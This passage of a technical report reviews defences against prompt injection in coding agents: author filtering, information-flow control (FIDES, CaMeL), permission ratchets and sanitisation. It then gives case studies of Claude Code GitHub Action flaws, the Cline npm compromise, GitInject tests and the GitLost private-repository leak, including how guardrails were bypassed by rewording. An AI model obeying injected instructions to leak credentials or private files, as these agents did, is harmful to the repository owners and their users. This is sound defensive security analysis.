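A system can also filter text by who wrote it. GitHub (2025) describes a "lockdown mode" for its MCP server, which gives agents access to repositories. When this mode is on, the server shows an agent reading a public repository only text by people with push access, who may change the code. If the agent requests an issue written by anyone else, it gets an error. If it requests the comments on an issue, the server leaves out those by people without push access.

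GitHub Agentic Workflows has a finer version called integrity filtering. As GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains, an item's level depends on who wrote it and on whether a maintainer has since endorsed it. The levels, from most to least trusted, are:

| Level | Text that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests (proposed code changes) that a maintainer has merged, and commits on the main branch |
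| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Text by outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Text by anonymous users and new users with no history |

A workflow's author chooses the lowest level the agent may read. In public repositories, GitHub sets this to "approved" by default. The filter removes everything below that level before the program builds the model's input, so the wording of a removed item can't affect the model.

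The filter works well for an agent that tidies the maintainers' own code, but an agent that sorts bug reports needs to read what outsiders write. In GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows*, an agent called repo-assist therefore lowers the threshold to "unapproved". This lets it do its job, but it also reads text from people nobody has vetted.

Maintainers can recover some of the lost usefulness without lowering the threshold for everyone. GitHub lets them list particular users, such as a contractor, whose text always counts as approved. They can also choose a label that approves a single item, so the agent may read an outsider's bug report once a maintainer has read it and attached the label. Labelling is safer than trusting every outsider, but somebody has to read each report first, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

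Filtering by author also assumes that the person who posted a text wrote it. If a trusted employee pasted a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, the email would count as approved, like everything else there. Narisetty and colleagues point out that systems that label data by source have the same weakness, since most of them trust whatever the user enters, including pasted text.

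The assistant needs the courier's notes to find out whether a parcel is missing, so the shop can't solve its problem by withholding them. Instead, the shop has to limit what the notes can cause the assistant to do.

### Permissions that depend on the source of the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. The system labels each piece of data as it comes in. When the agent combines several pieces, the system works out a label for the result. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy.

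There are two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its sources was. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. If R(x) is the set of people allowed to read x, then a result made from a and b has

R(result) = R(a) ∩ R(b).

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about them but isn't allowed to know yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read what it writes, which leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The system therefore won't let it send Marco a reply without asking. Neither email contains an injection, so a classifier would have nothing to block.

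With integrity labels, a single untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. If the policy forbids sending messages based on untrusted text, an agent that reads its user's email can't send anything. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

Both build on the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and can call tools, but it does not read untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The planning model refers to the text by a variable name, so it can pass the text on without reading it.

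Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which Microsoft developed. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her last three emails as a chat message:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. FIDES labels the emails untrusted, stores them and gives the model only a variable name.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
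3. The planning model calls the messaging tool, with the user as recipient and the second variable as the message. The policy allows the call because no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it.

An injected instruction in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty. It can't change the recipient, because the planning model never receives the instruction. A stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would block this summary along with the attack.

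Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user wants a calendar entry only when one of the emails asks for a meeting, the planning model has to learn something about what the emails say. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and show the planning model only that answer. An attacker might still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but a single yes or no leaves little room for new instructions.

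CaMeL works out a plan from the user's request, and an interpreter made of ordinary code carries it out. Every value has a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks the tag when the value reaches a tool. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it.

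The CaMeL paper also shows that an agent's actions can leak information even if no message contains it. For example, if an agent pays a supplier early only when the company's balance is above a certain amount, the supplier can learn something about the balance from the payment date.

### What FIDES gains and loses on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired each of AgentDojo's 36 injection tasks with every user task from the same environment and used GPT-4o as the model. An ordinary agent without a policy carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and reading the untrusted text. With the policy checks, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and concluded that none broke the policy.

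The protection made the agent much less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, with the mean of the four environments added.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
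| Mean | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The paper's summary reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, meaning an ordinary agent under the same policy. FIDES completes about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. A stronger model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's o1, which was better at using the variables, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. CaMeL's smaller loss is hard to compare directly because it was measured with a different model, o3, and a different policy.

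Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A strict policy has to block this, because injection attacks rely on the agent doing the same thing.

The researchers' labelling also helped FIDES, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear test of whether the enforcement works, but a company has to label its data before it knows where an attack will come from.

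Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an agent sorts public issues, one of which contains an injected instruction to publish a file of secrets. The agent may read the file, but the policy then stops it from posting a comment because the file's contents are private. The policy also blocks the file-writing tool once the agent has read an outsider's issue. But the comment tool in this example is configured to check only confidentiality, so an injected instruction could still determine the wording of a public comment if the agent had read nothing private.

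Microsoft lists two limits that affect everyday use. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats the tool's results as trusted and public, which weakens the protection without warning. Once an untrusted item enters the model's input, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item.

Labels are easier to use if the service supplies them. Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's MCP server to label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This blocks a known attack in which an issue in a public repository causes an agent to leak the contents of a private one. An agent working only on public repositories, or only on private ones, is not interrupted. The rule is crude, though, because it labels a maintainer's own code as untrusted if the repository is public, and an outsider's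 email as trusted if someone has copied it into a private repository.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for these systems comes from testing them against fixed sets of attacks, the method that had made classifiers look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which controls arguments but not sources, using a 7-billion-parameter open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get past it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small result because they used one weak model and one hand-written attack.

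Label checks are still likely to hold up better than classifiers, because rewording an injected instruction can change a classifier's score but not the record of which tool the text came from. To get past a label check, an attacker has to find a mislabelled source or a harmful action that the policy allows.

### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, proposed a related design in August 2026. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes an agent that starts each task with a set of permissions that can only shrink while it works.

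A task starts with only those permissions in the operator's template that both the agent's own service and the person or program starting the task also hold. This is an intersection like the one in the previous section, and policies set by the data's owners can reduce it further. The set never gains permissions during the task, so if Kₜ is the set after step t, then Kₜ₊₁ ⊆ Kₜ. Silverlock calls the mechanism that removes permissions the Trust Ratchet.

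In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It may also open a support case with the processor if something goes wrong.

1. The system gives the agent a ten-minute credential that covers the report, the two ledgers, the support case and the summary.
2. The agent requests the report, which the policy classifies as protected. The system holds the report back and first removes the agent's access to the processor, including the support cases.
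3. Every component that enforces permissions confirms the change. Only then does the model receive the report. If any confirmation is missing, the report stays blocked.
4. The agent reads the ledgers. One contains an injected instruction to attach the account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the system refuses because it has already removed that permission.

The agent can still post its summary, but only in a fixed format with a status and some totals, and no free-text field where the model could put the account history. The system has to remove the permission before the model reads the report. If it did so afterwards, another part of the agent might send the data out in between.

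FIDES and the Agent Access Model reduce permissions for partly different reasons. In FIDES, untrusted text can restrict what the agent may do next. The Agent Access Model is mainly meant to prevent leaks, so in its example reading protected data triggers the restriction, regardless of who wrote the data. But the policy can also check the initial prompt and any restored memory, and start the task with fewer permissions if it can't classify them.

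Because permissions never grow during a task, neither injected text nor the user can get more by asking. If the agent discovers a real problem after reading the report and needs to open a support case, someone has to authorise a new task. That is acceptable for a job that repeats every night, but it would be a nuisance in a personal assistant. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will also block harmless work, and suggests using records of past refusals to improve the templates. He adds that repeated refusals alone prove little, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

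He publishes no test results, so it is unclear how many ordinary tasks the model would interrupt. He also doesn't claim to have solved the problem of agents that several people share. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice must not use them to answer Bob. Running separate tasks for each person is safe but loses the shared context that made a single agent attractive.

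### The case for and against sanitising

Microsoft objects to sanitisation because it loses information and developers have to keep adjusting it as attackers adapt. For example, if an outsider reports that a page on another website crashes the program, GitHub's link filter may remove the page's address before the agent reads the report. Sanitisation can also make people overconfident. A diagram in GitHub's documentation marks the pipeline's output as "Safe for AI consumption", although the pipeline would not remove an injected instruction written in plain English.

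The best argument for sanitisation is that it can completely remove one flaw. Some programs for running models on a personal computer recognise role tags, the markers described earlier that show who sent each message, even in ordinary text. An outsider could therefore put a marker in a web page and make the model receive part of the page as a system message. OpenClaw deletes the common markers from outside text before the model reads it. This takes almost no work and rarely removes anything useful, and attackers can't get around it by rewording the attack, because the attack needs the marker itself. OpenClaw's developers say explicitly that deleting markers fixes only this flaw.

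OpenClaw also wraps outside text in visible boundary markers that name its source. The markers are only a hint to the model, and the results for Spotlighting, which works on a similar principle, suggest that a determined attacker could get past them.

Sanitisation also helps the people who check the agent's work. A maintainer who approves an outsider's issue needs to see the same text the model will read. If the issue contains hidden characters, she may approve an instruction she can't see. Removing those characters makes her approval more reliable, even though it doesn't help the model recognise instructions.

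The case for classifiers is weaker, but Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers block some unsophisticated attacks, such as those copied from elsewhere and posted widely. They don't estimate how common these attacks are, so it is hard to weigh this benefit against the legitimate messages that classifiers block by mistake.

The shop should therefore strip control characters and forged markers from delivery notes, since this is easy to do and no honest courier needs them. It should still set the refund tool's limits as if there were no sanitiser. The false delivery note described earlier would get past any sanitiser because it contains no instruction or anything else to strip out. The shop can catch it only by checking it against another record of the delivery.

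## A case where both controls failed: the Claude Code GitHub Action

The Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside GitHub repositories. Between January and August 2026, researchers reported a series of flaws in the action and in the example settings Anthropic supplied with it. Some were in the check on who could call the agent, and others were in the limits on what it could do. In one case, a loose limit on one agent let an outsider bypass the caller check on another agent.

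### What the action does and who may start it

Like the agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows, this one can start automatically when something happens in a repository. A file called a workflow sets out what to run, and GitHub runs it on a temporary machine called a runner.

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two modes. In interactive mode, someone writes "@claude" and a request, such as fixing a bug, in a comment, and the agent does the work and replies there. In automation mode, the workflow's author writes the instructions in advance, and the agent starts without a mention. A project might use automation mode to sort new issues, much as the shop's assistant sorts support requests.

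By default, the agent works through the Claude GitHub App, a program account that an administrator installs on the repository. The app can read and change code, issues and pull requests. The security researcher RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that it can also read and change discussions and workflow files. Several Claude products share the app, so an administrator has to accept all of its permissions or none. A team that wants to grant fewer permissions has to create its own app.

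By default, only users with write access may start the agent from an issue or pull request, though the workflow's author can change this. The default makes sense for these users because they can already change the code, so the agent gives them few new rights. But, as with any caller check, a trusted user can still start the agent on a page that contains an outsider's text.

### Accounts ending in "[bot]"

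The action's code checked callers' permission levels, but it exempted any account whose name ended in "[bot]". GitHub gives this ending to apps, and the exemption relied on the assumption that an administrator had installed any app that triggered the action. However, anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open issues in any public repository. GitHub correctly identified these accounts as apps, but the code treated an account's type as proof of permission, which confuses authentication with authorisation.

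In interactive mode, the action also checked that a human had triggered the run. Automation mode lacked this check, so an outsider with an app could start workflows that used that mode.

RyotaK then examined the workflow that sorted issues in Anthropic's own Claude Code repository. Its tool list covered only listing labels and reading, searching and updating issues, but Claude Code also allowed some commands that weren't on the list, and the runner held credentials far more powerful than the job needed. An injected instruction could lead the agent to disclose those credentials, and whoever obtained them could get the app's write access to the code. Both controls had failed, because the caller check admitted a stranger and the tool list didn't confine the agent to sorting issues.

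A similar workflow ran in the repository that holds the action's own code. An attacker could have altered the action there and so reached the projects that use it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the action in September 2026.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by applying the human check in automation mode as well. The action now rejects apps unless the workflow's author has listed them. Anthropic rated the severity of RyotaK's findings, including the ones described next, at 7.8 out of 10 and paid him $4,800.

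### A right that looked harmless

Agents that sort bug reports need to read text from outsiders, so the action has a setting that admits users without write access. Anthropic's official example for sorting issues set it to admit everyone. In its security documentation, Anthropic called the setting a significant risk and advised using it only with "extremely limited permissions", such as the right to edit issues.

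On 17 January, RyotaK reported that even this right was too much, because it covers everyone's issues and lets an agent rewrite or delete what other people wrote. The workflow also needed a key to Anthropic's paid model service. The action published a summary of each run on a public page, so even an agent with no other way to send information out could leak it there.

An outsider could use the example workflow to attack the main one, which was better protected. The outsider would first inject an instruction to obtain the sorting agent's token, which allowed editing issues. When a maintainer later opened an issue asking Claude for help, the outsider could change its text before the main agent read it. The main workflow's caller check would pass because the maintainer had started the run. The main agent would then treat the outsider's text as the maintainer's request and could act on it with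 the app's write access.

The two workflows seem reasonable separately but were unsafe together. The main one has a strict caller check, and the sorting one has few permissions. The caller check verified who had triggered the run, but the main agent acted on the text of the issue, which the sorting agent's token could change. Anyone who could use that token could therefore give instructions to the more powerful main agent. An action permitted in one workflow can defeat another workflow's caller check whenever it can change what the other agent reads as its caller's words.

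So operators can't judge an agent's permissions by looking only at its own workflow. They also need to check what else reads the things it can write. If the shop let its assistant correct spelling mistakes in support requests, and a separate agent issued refunds based on those requests, the assistant could change what a customer had asked for.

Anthropic dealt with the editing problem by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. It also stopped publishing the summaries by default and removed credentials from the environment of the programs that Claude Code starts. One command-line tool accepts either an issue number or a web address, so Anthropic added a check that allows only a plain issue number. This check is per-call authorisation on a very small scale. RyotaK bypassed some of the repairs, and the work took several rounds between February and April. Version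 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes.

He still advises against allowing outsiders to call the agent, and says he has reported about 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. His employer, GMO Flatt Security, sells security testing, but that many reported flaws is still a good reason to limit the agent's credentials as well.

The rule about late edits also had a weakness, because it depended on knowing exactly when the authorised run began. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, describes workflows that start when a maintainer applies a label. The action took the starting time from an event in the repository's history without checking that the event was the maintainer's. A user who could manage labels but not change code could therefore make the run appear to have started later, and a comment written after the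 maintainer's approval would reach the agent.

In Jha's test, the comment supplied a false value and contained no instructions. The maintainer's own task told the agent to copy that value into a file, and the agent committed the file. Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would have found nothing. The test used simulated GitHub responses and a local substitute for the model service, so it shows how the action's code behaves but not how many projects were exposed. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5, and Jha had no confirmation of a fix by 24 August.

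### A trusted caller and an outsider's files

Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a case in which the caller was a maintainer, whom the check should admit. When a maintainer asks the agent to review a pull request, the action copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner. That version can include a Claude Code settings file that names MCP servers for the agent to use, and the action approved all of them automatically. An outsider could therefore use the settings file to add a program that would run with access to the workflow's secrets as soon as the maintainer asked for the review.

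The program started without a decision by the model, so the model didn't have to obey any injected text, and a check on the agent's tool calls would have missed the program. The action had let the pull request's author choose part of the agent's configuration. Mellafe Zuvic's rule for ScopeGate, that a policy must come from data the operator controls, would have forbidden this.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the action now restores these settings from the pull request's target branch before Claude Code starts. OSV lists 1.0.74 as the first fixed version, while Tenable lists 1.0.78.

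Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. The next day, an automated reviewer on the reporting platform HackerOne classed it as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report at low severity, raised it to medium on 22 February and confirmed a fix on 24 March. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 5.3 and states that an attack needed a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the agent on the pull request. That condition does little to reduce the risk, because reviewing pull requests is one of the action's main uses.

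### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers used the Claude Code action to build an agent that sorted new issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands.

The sorting agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. However, workflows in a repository can share a cache, a store of files kept between runs to save time. The workflow that published Cline's nightly releases loaded files from the same cache and held the publishing credentials. Someone who could run commands through the sorting agent could therefore steal those credentials by planting altered files for the release workflow to load. As with the edited issues, the agent could write to something that a more powerful workflow relied on.

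The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. According to *Clinejection*, which he wrote as adnanthekhan, he tried several more times to reach the company, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 10 February, an anonymous source told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

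On 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant described earlier, on users' machines. The version was available for about eight hours and reached roughly 4,000 systems, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Cline found no malicious code in the version. The damage could have been much worse. Khan found that the nightly credentials could also publish Cline's editor extension, which the company had said was installed five million times.

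Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the sorting agent the thief's most obvious way in, but not a proven one. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* likewise states only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent.

Cline has since removed the agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Its release workflows no longer use the cache. Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system in which each publishing workflow proves its identity when it runs, so there is no long-lived token to steal or forget to revoke.

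### A gap in the sandbox

In June 2026, Microsoft published an analysis of another flaw in the same action. When a workflow admits users without write access, Claude Code runs shell commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed. Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside this sandbox and could reach the key to Anthropic's model service. In a laboratory test, an injected instruction led the agent to disclose the key. Neither the model's tendency to refuse such requests nor GitHub's scanner for leaked keys prevented this.

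Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April. On 5 May, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that stops the tool from opening several sensitive system files, which protects against the known route. Microsoft points out that the key would not have been there to read if the tool had run in the same sandbox as the shell.

Microsoft also found outsiders attempting such attacks in public repositories. In a copy of a large documentation project, somebody opened an issue that looked like a feature request and led an agent to prepare a change that would have put a malicious script on a web page. The agent used its tools for searching, reading and proposing changes as its operator had set them up, so a list of allowed tools would not have stopped the attack. A maintainer or an automatic process would still have had to accept the change.

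### Which control failed, and which would have helped

The third column of the table is inferred from how each attack worked, since nobody has rerun the attacks with those limits in place.

| Failure | Control that failed | What would have contained the damage | What the repair strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts ending in "[bot]" | Caller control, then action control | Credentials good only for sorting issues | Caller control |
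| Open sorting agent and edited issues | Action control on the sorting agent, which undid caller control on the main one | A sorting agent that could add labels but not edit text | Action control, and the filter on what the main agent reads |
| Movable cut-off | The filter on late text | Human review of the agent's commits before anything uses them | No confirmed repair by 24 August |
| Outsider's settings file | Action control: an outsider could add programs to the agent | A workflow without valuable secrets | Action control |
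| Cline's sorting agent | Both | No shell, and a separate cache for releases | Action control, by removing the agent and the shared cache |
| File-reading tool outside the sandbox | Action control | A process that did not hold the key | Action control |

Anthropic closed the gap in the caller check within four days. Limiting what the agent could do took months, because information could leave by several routes, and each needed its own fix. The quicker repair is not a reason to prioritize caller control, because the repaired check did nothing about the settings file, and a project that wants outsiders' bug reports sorted automatically has to switch the check off.

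For such cases, Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow should never have all three of these: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule has to cover connected workflows together, as Cline's shared cache shows. A project can remove the untrusted input by controlling callers and filtering what the agent reads, or it can remove one of the other two by limiting the agent. A bug-sorting agent needs to read outsiders' text, so the project has to limit the agent's permissions. GitHub does this in its own agent workflows, where the agent is read-only by default and a separate step handles writes.

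### GitInject: testing the controls in live repositories

Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks of this kind more systematically. Their program, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real agent workflow in it and submits an issue or pull request containing the attack. When the run ends, the program checks what has changed in the repository and then deletes the repository. If the attack was meant to produce a misleading review, a language model judges the result, and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

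They tried eleven attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one of the models tested. They ran each test five times, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result.

The team also compared these results with predictions from three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of 69 attack cases, 14 succeeded in live repositories. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. A simulated shell does not contain the credentials that a real runner may leave exposed. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the three benchmarks were not designed for this setting, but the comparison limits what can be concluded from the earlier AgentDojo results. Those results show how a model and a policy behave together, but they can't reveal a flaw like the unsandboxed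 file reader.

The most successful attacks used the file where a project keeps standing instructions for its agent. An outsider adds such a file to a pull request, and the agent loads it as if the project's owners had written it. Seven of nine models followed both attacks of this kind. When the injected instructions were in the pull request's description instead, six of the nine resisted every attempt to steal credentials or distort the review. Models have become better at resisting instructions from strangers, but this helps little if the surrounding program presents those instructions as the owner's. The fix for the settings file that Tenable reported doesn't obviously cover this case, since OSV doesn't list the instruction file among those restored.

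Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed the instructions in both. The Next Web also reports that in a real attempt in February, a Claude-based reviewer detected a poisoned configuration file and refused to follow it.

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence interfered with normal reviews.

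| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Repository token not stored on the runner | 5 | 6 |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 |
| Instruction and other Markdown files removed | 4 | 3 |
| Token, tool and file measures together | 4 | 2 |
| Only listed authors may start the agent | 4 | 0 |
| Token, tool, file and author measures together | 3 | 0 |

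The restriction on authors is a form of caller control. It stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it would not have stopped an instruction file that a maintainer had merged earlier. It also denies outsiders the automatic review the agent was there to provide, and five sample tasks can hardly measure that loss.

Restricting the tools stopped the four attempts to steal credentials. It didn't stop four attacks that made the agent overlook a security flaw, or one that ran up the owner's bill with long requests. A review is the agent's normal output, so a rule about tool calls can't distinguish a genuine review from a manipulated one. Preventing the agent from merging changes stopped it from acting on its reviews by itself, but didn't correct them.

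The tests were small, and an attack that succeeds up to 43% of the time could still fail five times in a row. The researchers also assumed a project that lets outsiders start its agent without anyone's approval, and they changed the trigger of Google's workflow so that such runs could access its secrets. Anthropic says its standard review workflow runs only on branches within the project because GitHub withholds secrets from runs that start from an outsider's copy of a public repository. Many of the 30,300 workflow files are therefore probably less exposed than the test repositories were.

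If a maintainer has to approve each run, an outsider can't start the agent alone. But once the maintainer approves a run, the agent reads the same files with the same permissions, as it did in the case Tenable found. For projects that must accept outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend that a person review the changes the agent approves or that the agent only give advice.

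## Combining the controls in one design

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines a caller check, text filters, tool limits and delayed writes in one product. A developer describes a task in a text file, and GitHub's compiler turns the file into an automated workflow that runs an AI agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. GitHub (2026) called the product "security-first by design" when it announced the public preview in June 2026. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released the product to all its free and paid plans on 28 October.

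The designers assume that the agent may turn against its operator. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that they expect it to try to read and write things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The other layers must therefore work without the agent's cooperation.

### One issue, from report to reply

Suppose the online shop publishes the code for its checkout page in a public repository, and an outsider opens an issue saying that the page rejects Irish postcodes. The shop has a workflow that runs the agent when somebody assigns an issue to a person. The agent looks for a likely cause in the code and replies in a comment.

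The compiler provides some of the protection before any issue arrives. In strict mode, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent write permissions, leaves out the network settings or allows wildcard domains. It can check only what the workflow contains, not what the agent will later do.

When a maintainer assigns the issue, a small job checks the role of the account that triggered the run. If the role is too low, GitHub skips the remaining jobs. This check is useful only if the person who triggers a run can also vouch for the text that the agent reads. Here the maintainer passes the check, but the agent reads an issue that the outsider wrote.

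The next job sanitises the issue with the pattern-based steps described earlier. Even if the role check let in the wrong person, this job removes untrusted links and disarms markup tags. These steps catch only dangerous text that looks unusual. Microsoft (2026) found injected instructions inside HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display on an issue's page but a model can read. GitHub's sanitiser keeps the words of such a comment, so the maintainer may assign an issue containing a sentence she has never seen.

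The integrity filter runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools and removes text by authors with too little standing. If the agent fetches an old comment by a stranger, the filter can remove an instruction that the sanitiser would have missed. This relies on an author's standing being a good guide to whether their text is safe. The filter gives less protection against the issue that started the run than against other text in the repository, because it acts on the agent's tool calls and the issue's text can also reach the model directly from the sanitising job.

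The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment, with read-only permissions. A separate proxy holds the key to the model service, and the gateway holds the GitHub token. If the filters fail and the model follows an outsider's instructions, the agent still can't change the shop's code or reveal the key or the token, which it doesn't have. It can read anything the gateway's token gives access to, so this layer depends on the operator choosing a token with narrow access.

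GitHub had to compromise on isolation because coding agents need compilers and other programs from the machine they run on. The agent can read the machine's files but not change them, and GitHub hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. The agent could still read a sensitive file in a folder that GitHub overlooked.

A list of permitted tools and a list of permitted domains limit the agent further. The tool list might let the agent read issues and search code but not delete a repository. A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only the listed domains. Even if an attacker could run any program inside the container, that program couldn't contact a server outside the domain list. Both lists depend on the permitted tools and domains being safe from misuse.

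When the agent finds the postcode bug, it proposes a comment, which a program called safe outputs saves instead of posting. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the type and number of writes the agent proposed. The workflow's author might allow only comments, or at most three pull requests per run. The code also removes unwanted links and known secrets. An attacker who fully controls the agent can therefore only add a few proposals to the queue.

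These checks catch a harmful write if it is the wrong kind, exceeds the limit or contains a recognisable pattern. The search for secrets compares text with the exact values of the secrets named in the workflow, so it can find a copied password but not a page of private source code. Delaying the writes also makes the agent less useful, because it has stopped by the time GitHub opens a pull request and can't see a failed test and correct its work in the same run.

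A separate AI agent then reviews the proposals alongside the original prompt and passes or fails them. It might notice a back door in a code change that no pattern would match. It has no write permissions, so if injected text misleads it too, the worst it can do is give the wrong verdict. It doesn't see the live repository, so it can catch a danger only if the danger is visible in the proposals or the prompt. The shop can add conventional security scanners to this stage and, according to Rojas, require a person's approval before any write.

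Finally, another job posts the comment. In the sample workflow on the product's website, GitHub gives this job permission only to write to issues. Even if a harmful comment passes all the earlier checks, the job can't alter the code.

In the Claude Code action, permission to write to issues was dangerous because the sorting agent's token could change other people's text. GitHub's design gives that permission to a job that runs fixed code, and only after the agent has stopped. An outsider who takes over the agent can influence the wording of one comment but can't use the token for anything else.

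Developers can still work around these protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If the shop adds its own job to publish the agent's output, the shop also has to supply the checks.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security published an attack on this product called GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow much like the shop's. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive asked for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment.

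Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories for the test, so no other organisation's data leaked. The private file was a short introductory text with almost no content, but the agent would have published a valuable file in the same way.

Accounts differ on who triggered the workflow. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an analysis based on the published test files, states that the researchers assigned it themselves. In both accounts, assigning the issue, not opening it, triggered the workflow, so a check on whoever assigned it would not have examined the issue's author. Levi claims that an attacker need only open an issue and wait, which is true if the organisation assigns issues automatically or a maintainer assigns this one during routine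 work. He adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

Most of the layers were active and behaved as configured. According to mcp.directory, the workflow declared read-only permissions and allowed one kind of write, a comment. The agent changed nothing in the private repository. The firewall didn't prevent the leak because the data left through the comment. The limit on writes didn't prevent it either, because the agent proposed only one comment and the policy accepted any content in it.

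The integrity filter's behaviour is less clear. mcp.directory lists the filter as an active defence, but the settings it quotes contain a placeholder instead of the filter's threshold. Also, if the researchers posted the issue from an account that owned the repository, the filter would have treated the text as approved. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would treat text from a real outsider.

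Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails against such a leak worked at first, but that adding one ordinary word to the request got past them. mcp.directory believes that this word misled the reviewing agent. Expert Insights attributes the initial refusal to Copilot's built-in guardrails, although the published workflow file names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Levi describes the model as reframing its output rather than refusing, which fits the working agent better than the reviewer. On every account, the safeguard depended on a language model's judgement, which a small change of wording could alter.

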